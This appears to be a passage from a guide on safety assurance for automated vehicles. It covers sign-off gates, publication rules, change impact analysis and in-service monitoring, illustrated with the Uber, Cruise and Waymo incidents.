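
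The developer must check that the two services are separate. If technicians have already fitted the new cameras to 12 of the 20 shuttles, only the other eight may run by day. The developer must also check whether each fault could exist in the daytime shuttles. The camera faults cannot, but an unexplained delay in the backup brake could, because the brakes are the same. In that case daytime service would have to stop too.

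### Uber's fatal test drive in 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle, a Volvo with Uber's experimental automated driving system, had an operator in the driver's seat. The most detailed account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

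The ADS detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Its classification changed several times between vehicle, bicycle and other, and each change discarded her earlier positions, so the system could not predict her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed it to suppress hard braking for one second in such situations, in case the alarm was false or the operator took over. After that second, the design ruled out emergency braking because braking could now only reduce the severity of the crash and could not prevent it. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact.

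Uber could have listed at least three open items before that night:

- The ADS did not expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk. Uber's fleet had travelled the route about 50,000 times, and operators had met such pedestrians and trained for them.
- Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking because its radar might interfere with Uber's. In later tests on a closed course, a standard Volvo of the same model avoided a dummy or slowed down considerably before hitting it.
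- A few months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one, which allowed it to run more vehicles.

The first item left Uber without support for a central claim, that the vehicle would avoid pedestrians on this route. Uber relied on the operator to compensate for this weakness but did little to make sure she paid attention. It banned phones and filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule. Given that record, Uber should have held automated driving on this route under the rule for open items until it had a safeguard that worked.

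The question about the law would not have stopped the tests, because Arizona had no approval process that focused on safety.

A condition that depends on one person's uninterrupted attention is weak even if that person means well. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start braking or steering. But it also cited research that found people monitor automation badly, and do worse when it seldom fails.

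These items are much easier to sort after the crash than they would have been before it. An empty list of open items is reassuring only if someone competent has searched for them. Uber's test division may not have had a list at all, because it had no formal safety plan and no manager who worked only on safety.

Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day and resumed nine months later. When it resumed, it kept Volvo's emergency braking on, put a second operator back in the vehicle, and monitored the operators' attention in real time. It tested only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph instead of 45, which cuts the braking distance to less than a third. In Uber's simulation of the crash, newer software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the impact. That result supports a claim about one known situation, so the restrictions were still necessary for the many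 others that nobody had simulated.

### Four ways to publish

A hold on the night service need not stop every document about it. The developer may issue the assurance package as final, submit it to an authority, publish a summary or advertise the service, and readers rely on each of these differently. The rules below are also a synthesis, and local law on advertising and confidentiality may be stricter.

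| Publication | What must be closed | What may stay out | With open gaps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final assurance package | Every gate, with all conditions and one baseline | Nothing that a signatory needs | No |
| Submission to an authority | Everything the authority requires at that stage | Only what the authority agrees not to see | Yes, if it accepts drafts and the gaps are marked |
| Public summary | Every claim that the summary presents as established | Attack methods, personal data and trade secrets | Yes, if the summary states them |
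| Advertisement | Every safety claim, under all the conditions a customer would assume | Technical detail whose absence misleads nobody | No |

A final package may contain conditional acceptances, because a specialist who sets a condition has made a decision, but it may not contain placeholders for pending test results.

If seeing a redacted passage would change a reader's conclusion about safety, the developer has to keep the fact and remove only the sensitive detail. A public summary could state that testers found a way to alter the camera software and that the service port is now disconnected, without explaining the attack. It could not omit the ban on driving in rain by calling it a trade secret. Partial disclosure is workable, as the engineering analysis of the Cruise crash shows. Its public version appeared as an appendix to the law firm's report, with confidential business information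 blacked out.

Sharing a draft of the safety case with outsiders can be useful even during a hold, since they may find flaws while the team still has time to fix them. The first page should label it a draft, name the baseline, list the missing evidence and state that the night service does not have permission to start. The draft should mark claims without evidence as open, because some readers will remember a forecast such as "We expect the rain tests to confirm this" as a result.

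Advertising needs the strictest rule because a slogan has no room for conditions. Most people would take "Our shuttles see in the dark" to mean that the shuttles can handle any dark street. The evidence covers one route, on dry roads, and includes a detection distance of only 16 m for a dark coat under a failed lamp. The developer could advertise that the shuttle slows down where the light is poor, which is true and something passengers can see for themselves.

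### What Cruise disclosed in 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m). Cruise (2024) reports an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which interviewed 88 people and reviewed more than 205,000 documents.

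Shortly after midnight, Cruise's communications staff drafted a statement for reporters saying that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". They did not yet know that the car had dragged the pedestrian. An engineering director reported the dragging in the company's internal chat at 3:45 a.m. Senior leaders discussed it before 7 a.m. and decided not to amend what Cruise had already published, because they feared that editing it would damage the company's credibility. Staff kept giving reporters the false sentence into the afternoon, and Cruise did not delete it from its prepared statements until 13 October.

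Cruise employees also briefed NHTSA by video call that morning. They meant to show the whole recording and answer questions, but the part showing the dragging did not play, and nobody mentioned it. At 1:40 p.m. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video. At 2:37 p.m. it filed the written report due within a day of the crash. The report omitted the dragging, although the form called for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". The paralegal who wrote it had not heard about the dragging, although more than 100 colleagues had. The ten-day report repeated the omission, and Cruise did not correct it until 3 November.

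Cruise had one day to file, so it could not hold the report until its engineers had finished their analysis. It could have reported that the car had moved again with the pedestrian underneath and that its engineers were still investigating why. When a legal deadline comes before the analysis is finished, the report should be incomplete but honest, and someone who knows the facts must read it before it goes out.

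Sending the video did not correct the written report. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a civil penalty of $1.5 million. The company had reviewed its earlier crash reports and added necessary details to four of them, all for low-speed crashes without severe injuries. Two months later it accepted a $500,000 criminal fine for giving the agency a false record, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

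The accounts differ on intent. Quinn Emanuel concluded in January 2024 that the evidence so far did not establish an attempt to mislead regulators. The law firm had not interviewed the regulators, and its clients included both Cruise and its owner, General Motors. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, notes that the report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions. In the later agreement, Cruise accepted responsibility for a charge that includes the intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation. Under the publication rule, the reports should not have gone out without mentioning the dragging, whatever the intent.

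On the afternoon of 3 October, Cruise's safety and engineering teams also asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a quick fix. The chief executive and the chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify it, given the fleet's overall record. This was Cruise's first pedestrian injury in over five million miles. But that mileage mainly shows how rarely its cars hit people. It provides almost no evidence about what a car does with someone underneath it, and in the one known case the car had moved. Cruise could have suspended driverless service, or programmed the cars to stay put after any collision until a person had checked the scene, if the engineers could make that change reliable in time.

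### Does waiting cost lives?

Human drivers continue to kill people while automated vehicles await their final sign-offs. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* quotes Mark Rosekind, then head of NHTSA, who pointed out in 2016 that 35,200 people had died on American roads the previous year and warned, "If we wait for perfect, we'll be waiting for a very, very long time."

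In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND used a model to compare a policy that allows automated vehicles once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies that wait until they are 75% or 90% safer. According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*, the earlier start could prevent thousands of deaths over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30. In the long term, the earlier start saved more lives under every combination of conditions they examined.

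RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) argued that even vehicles slightly less safe than human drivers might save lives overall if their developers used early deployment to improve them quickly.

This is a serious argument against demanding perfection, but it rests on long-term projections. RAND's *Enemy of Good* (2017), an online tool for trying out different assumptions, describes the forces behind those projections as deeply uncertain. An early start can also backfire. After the crash in San Francisco, Cruise suspended driverless service across the United States and recalled all 950 of its cars, as Newsday reports.

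A regulator would also have to know that a vehicle is 10% safer. One expert quoted by Medical Xpress (2017) saw no consensus on how to compare automated vehicles with human drivers. Even with an agreed method, a small improvement takes very long to prove. Let N be the number of deaths that human drivers would cause over some distance. A fleet that is 10% safer would cause about 0.9N. To show with 95% confidence that it is safer at all, it needs roughly

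0.9N + 1.645 · √(0.9N) < N

which requires N to be at least 244. At the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that is about 22 billion miles, during which the fleet itself would kill some 220 people. A fleet that is 90% safer could show that it beats human drivers within a few hundred million miles. The modest improvement that would justify an early start is therefore much harder to demonstrate than the large one. Injuries are more frequent than deaths and provide evidence sooner, but they are not a perfect guide to deaths.

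Others object to the focus on averages. *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* calls net statistical safety too abstract and says developers should also address particular concentrations of risk.

Delaying the shuttle's release briefly would do little harm. Suppose human drivers seriously injure 30 people per 100 million km on comparable streets at night, and the shuttle would seriously injure 20 if it met all its criteria. In a month, 20 shuttles would cover 96,000 km. If each kilometre replaced one driven by a human, a month's delay would lead to about 0.01 more serious injuries, or roughly one for every eight years of delay.

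Suppose the shuttle reacts late to pedestrians in dark clothing in one encounter in 500, instead of the permitted one in 2,500. With one encounter every 2,000 km and a serious injury after one late reaction in five, this adds 16 serious injuries per 100 million km. The total rises to 36, so starting on time would do more harm than waiting. The argument that delay causes harm depends on the vehicle already being safer than the drivers it replaces, which is in doubt if the claim about pedestrians is unsupported.

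The argument does apply to clerical items, which can delay service by a month without making anyone safer. It applies even more strongly to repairs. If the night software also fixes a dangerous fault in the daytime shuttles, the developer should test that fix separately and release it as soon as it has the necessary sign-offs and approval, even if the night service has to wait.

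## What reopens a closed gate after release?

Six months into the night service, the developer wants to give the shuttles a better pedestrian detector. The existing sign-offs cover the baseline with the old detector, so nobody has yet judged the new one. A gate can also reopen without an update if a new security flaw or data from the road contradict something a specialist relied on.

### Change impact analysis for a new pedestrian detector

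A change impact analysis determines which claims a change could affect, which evidence no longer applies and who has to review it again. Suppose the new detector is a neural network trained on more night-time images. The cameras, the brakes and the software that detects other vehicles stay the same. The team works through five steps:

1. Describe the change and its side effects. The new network needs 30 ms longer to process an image.
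2. Follow the recorded links from the detector to every claim that depends on it.
3. Sort the evidence for those claims into what still applies, what needs a new argument and what is stale.
4. Look for effects that no link records, by asking the owners of neighbouring functions what they assume about the detector. One of them may point out that it shares a processor with the software that responds to brake faults.
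5. Run the missing tests, obtain the signatures and freeze a new baseline.

The extra 30 ms affects the brakes, even though nobody has changed them. Any time added to the shuttle's normal reaction leaves that much less time for the backup brake to take over. At 40 km/h the fault-tolerant time interval falls from 207 ms to 177 ms, which is below the signed limit of 200 ms for the backup brake. The limit holds again if the new network detects pedestrians from 25.3 m instead of 25 m, so the functional safety engineer needs a SOTIF test result before she can sign.

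| Speciality | Stale | Still valid | New sign-off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional safety | The brake's time limit, and the fault tests if the processor is shared | Hazard ratings, hardware metrics | Yes, for the timing |
| SOTIF | Detection distances, simulation comparisons, data report for the network | Acceptance criteria, encounter rates on the route | Yes |
| Cybersecurity | Nothing, if the network arrives through the usual protected update | Threat analysis, penetration tests | No |
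| Privacy | The list of purposes for street video | Access log, deletion software | Yes, before training starts |
| Homologation | The software version on the certificate | Audit of the safety management system | Yes, after the authority's answer |

The privacy reviewer is involved because the company kept the street video for finding and testing late reactions, and the team now wants to use it for a new purpose, training the network. If the team also trains on the 600 clips reserved for testing, those clips can no longer serve as an independent test.

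The cybersecurity reviewer doesn't have to sign again, but she should see the reasons and be able to object. If the update had also replaced the software that detects other vehicles, she would have to review it, because she rated forged remote guidance on the assumption that the shuttle can detect oncoming cars in the dark.

### When updates come faster than reviews

The 7,500 track encounters with dummies took 625 hours, or 78 nights of eight dark hours each. A team that released a new detector every two months would never finish testing one before the next was ready. Because the cameras haven't changed, the team can feed the recordings of those encounters to the new network and repeat only a few hundred on the track to check that the results match. The recordings become weaker evidence each time engineers tune a network to do well on them, so the team should replace some with fresh runs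 for every release.

The safety case also has to be updated as the system changes. Chen and colleagues point out that maintaining one by hand takes a lot of time and tends to introduce inconsistencies, especially when the system changes quickly. To automate part of the work, Sorokin, Bouchekir and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus*, used a framework that connects engineering tools to build and update the case for an industrial automated valet parking system. The framework could create and maintain the necessary evidence from a predefined argument pattern, though they describe their experience as preliminary.

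*ACCESS* (2024) goes further by having software re-evaluate selected parts of the safety case while the system operates. The software only reports whether the argument still holds and may not take control of the system. This limit is sensible because an error in the evaluation software could otherwise stop a shuttle on a tram track.

*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* distinguishes three kinds of repair after release. The team may only need to recalibrate an assumption or a threshold. It may have to change the structure of the argument, for instance by adding a claim. Or it may find that the general pattern it started from is faulty, and then future projects need the correction too. The paper demonstrates its method on the small truck example and leaves a full case for later work.

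These methods would help the shuttle's team most with routine checks, such as finding every test report that names the old detector. But they depend on recorded links. If nobody has recorded that the brake's time limit depends on the detector's speed, the software will leave the limit marked as valid.

### UN Regulation No. 156 and the software identification number

UN Regulation No. 156 governs software updates and, like the cybersecurity regulation, has two main requirements. The manufacturer needs a certificate for its software update management system, valid for up to three years, and an approval of the vehicle type with regard to updates. The management system consists of processes for identifying software versions, finding the vehicles an update is meant for, checking compatibility, and recording whether the update affects anything an authority has approved. If an over-the-air update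 fails partway through, the vehicle must return to the previous version or go into a safe state.

The regulation also defines a software identification number, the RXSWIN. The X stands for the number of a UN regulation, so R157SWIN identifies the software relevant to the approval for automated lane keeping. The manufacturer must change the RXSWIN when a software change leads to an extended or new approval. Two versions that differ only in ways irrelevant to the approval can share an RXSWIN, so the shuttle's release record must also include the exact software version.

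If an update, such as a new colour on the passenger display, doesn't affect any approved characteristic, the manufacturer records its reasons and installs the update. Other updates follow the same rules as the change to night service, so the new pedestrian detector needs an extension of the approval.

A series of amendments to the regulation makes the number mandatory for updates after a vehicle's registration, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. According to the same summary, the manufacturer of vehicles no longer in production may apply for a new approval to distinguish the software in registered vehicles from that in new ones, and authorities should avoid duplicate tests where possible. This will matter to the shuttle's operator if the developer switches production to a new model and keeps updating the old one.

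An urgent repair may also need an extension. The developer should agree with the authority in advance on how to handle such cases, and it can restrict the service until the extension is granted.

### Linking an indicator to a claim

A safety performance indicator (SPI) measures how safely vehicles perform in service. Lagging indicators count outcomes such as crashes and injuries, and leading indicators count precursors such as near misses. TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs Outcome reporting*, a British research report, argues that regulators need both because accident statistics alone are not enough.

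To be useful in a safety case, an indicator must be tied to a claim and have a threshold. In the truck example, one claim is that the truck measures snowfall correctly, and the indicator is how often it fails to detect snow. Crossing the threshold starts an analysis of the cause, which may lead to a different threshold, better sensors or a narrower ODD.

For the shuttle, an obvious indicator is the number of late reactions to pedestrians in dark clothing who cross close ahead. The claim allows one in 2,500 encounters. Twenty shuttles together meet about 1.6 such pedestrians a night, or 144 in 90 nights. If the claim is true, the probability of at least one late reaction in that time is 5.6%, so a single case is reason to reopen the claim. But if the shuttles react late five times as often as the claim allows, there is still a 75% chance that 90 nights will pass without a late reaction.

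The team therefore adds a leading indicator that produces more data. Each night the fleet passes 400 pedestrians in dark clothing, most of whom never step into the road. Software later calculates the distance at which the shuttle first detected each of them. In the first months, this distance was below 25 m for 2% of them, or 56 a week, mostly because parked cars had hidden them.

The team sets the threshold at 75 late detections a week. If nothing has changed and the detections are independent, chance alone will cause a false alarm about once every two years. If the share of late detections doubles, the count will almost certainly cross the threshold in the first week. Crossing it reopens the claim that the shuttle detects pedestrians from 25 m, and the SOTIF reviewer and the functional safety engineer must both respond because they relied on that distance.

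Raising the threshold to 90 would be the easiest response. That is legitimate if, for example, the city has put up a row of advertising columns that hide people on the pavement, and the reviewers agree that the shuttle still reacts in time. Without such an explanation, raising the threshold only turns off the warning.

### The European Commission's study of indicators

In October 2026 the European Commission presented a study to the UN's working group on automated driving. The study tested which indicators separate crashes from normal driving, using 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, an American study that recorded volunteers driving their own cars. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the distance to the vehicle ahead had an "area under the curve" of 0.883, compared with 0.832 for time to collision, which is how long two vehicles would take to collide if neither changed speed or direction.

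An area under the curve of 0.883 means that the indicator rates a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving 88.3% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%, so both indicators contain information about danger. The result is less impressive the closer to impact the measurement stopped, because the distance to the car ahead always shrinks to zero in a rear-end crash.

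The data do not show that either indicator works for automated vehicles. Human drivers often crash because they look away, while an ADS may keep a perfect distance from the car ahead and fail to recognise a person on the pavement. The distance to the vehicle ahead also gives no information about a pedestrian crossing an empty street, the main concern for the shuttle. The Commission plans to extend the analysis to more datasets and to collect field data.

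Even a good indicator produces mostly false alarms when crashes are rare. Suppose an indicator catches 80% of crashes and wrongly flags 15% of normal stretches of driving, and one stretch in 100,000 ends in a crash. Then only about one in 19,000 flagged stretches ends in a crash. The shuttle's team could use such an indicator to compare months, but not to conclude from a single alarm that a shuttle is unsafe.

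### In-service reporting under the new UN rules

UN Regulation No. 185 and GTR 26 require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles in service and report to the authorities. Under earlier UN guidelines, such reporting was meant to check whether experience on the road confirms the safety assessment made before release, find new scenarios for future tests, and let other manufacturers learn from an incident. A UN task force set up in September 2026 is working on the exchange of information about scenarios.

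According to GlobalAutoRegs, experts drafting the November 2026 guidance document proposed adding references for safety performance indicators, including SAE's metrics for the driving task and its standard for data loggers. The shuttle's developer could take its definitions from these documents but would still have to choose thresholds that fit its own claims.

The details may still change. In October the Commission put forward possible amendments on monitoring and reporting, and Britain listed open questions about what a manufacturer must report after a vehicle stops itself because of a fault, a collision or an exit from its ODD. If every stop must be reported and 20 shuttles stop for delivery vans 30 times a night, an authority could easily overlook the one stop caused by a failing camera.

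### Waymo's school-bus recall

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. Waymo's vehicles had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the vehicles predict what other road users will do. After this change, some vehicles that had stopped for a school bus classified themselves as blocking it and drove past the stop arm. Waymo gives this explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

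| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | The release reaches most of the fleet. |
| 22 September | Waymo's field monitoring records the first known case. |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation after an incident in Georgia. |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee orders a repair outside the normal release schedule. |
| 5–17 November | The repaired software gradually reaches all affected vehicles. |
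| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall. |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, which covers 3,067 vehicles. |

The prediction software and the feature for giving way were each meant to improve the driving, but their combination caused the fault. An impact analysis might have found the fault if it included asking the feature's owner what the feature assumed about the predictions. The recall report doesn't state what Waymo had tested before the release.

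Waymo decided on a repair 38 days after the first known case. When NHTSA opened its investigation, Waymo's vehicles were driving about two million miles a week, and the agency thought similar incidents had probably already happened. Waymo knows of 12 citations and no collisions from this fault.

The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 violations and asked Waymo not to drive while children were travelling to and from school. On 24 November an NHTSA official asked the company whether it would comply (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo refused, according to Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025). It believed a software update had made its vehicles better than human drivers around school buses. But Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) notes that the district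 had reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. Pausing for a few hours on school days would have been a modest precaution until somebody had explained those incidents.

A case in January 2026 had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes a Waymo vehicle that stopped correctly and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the vehicle drove past the bus. Five human drivers also passed it, which supports Waymo's point that people often break this rule. The case shows that the claim "the vehicle stays stopped for a school bus" depended on the assistants as well as the software, so fixing the software alone could not be enough.

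*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the district had counted 24 violations by mid-January. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a further investigation, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the repair was adequate. The agency said most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the repair, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

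Waymo replies that it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). This is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a citation requires somebody to record the violation. A count of how many stopped school buses the vehicles met, and how often the vehicles drove past them, would be much better evidence.

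### When to restrict or suspend the service

Waymo restricted its service sooner when its vehicles drove into construction zones on freeways. After six such events in Phoenix in April 2026, its Field Safety Committee limited freeway driving until the vehicles could handle closures better. On 18 May seven vehicles drove between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco, and the committee restricted freeway driving again the next day. Waymo began installing repaired software on 16 June and resumed freeway service from 25 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

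The problem returned in the autumn, when three vehicles entered a construction closure south of San Francisco. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The recall of all 4,488 vehicles followed on 30 November.

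The company had reacted quickly in the spring, so the decision to resume deserves more scrutiny than the decision to stop. The zero-event rule gives the minimum evidence needed to resume. If a fault occurred in 1 of 200 encounters before a repair, the team needs about 600 varied encounters without it to be 95% confident that the rate has fallen at all.

When Waymo's vehicles had trouble with flooded roads, the company first excluded conditions with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads and developed the final repair afterwards (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*). The shuttle's developer could agree on these triggers before the first night:

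| Trigger | First response | Normal service resumes when |
|---|---|---|
| A shuttle injures someone and may have contributed to the accident. | Suspend every shuttle with the same baseline | The cause is known and the repaired release has its sign-offs. |
| A fault returns after a repair. | Suspend the affected use | The team knows why the first repair failed. |
| A shuttle reacts late to a pedestrian. | 30 km/h on the whole route | The reviewers have confirmed or corrected the claim. |
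| The weekly count of late detections reaches 75. | Review within a day, and 30 km/h if nobody can explain the count | The count has an explanation that both reviewers accept. |
| A weakness appears only in fog. | No service in fog | Tests in fog meet the criteria. |
| A shuttle sends no monitoring data for a night. | Keep it in the depot | The data are back and someone has checked the gap. |

The person on duty should be able to suspend the service without asking anyone, because the executive who signed the release may not answer the phone at 2 a.m. Resuming it should require approval from that executive and from the specialists whose claims are in doubt. The plan should also have each shuttle continue slowly to the next stop and let its passengers out there, rather than in an unlit street, unless the fault makes further driving dangerous.
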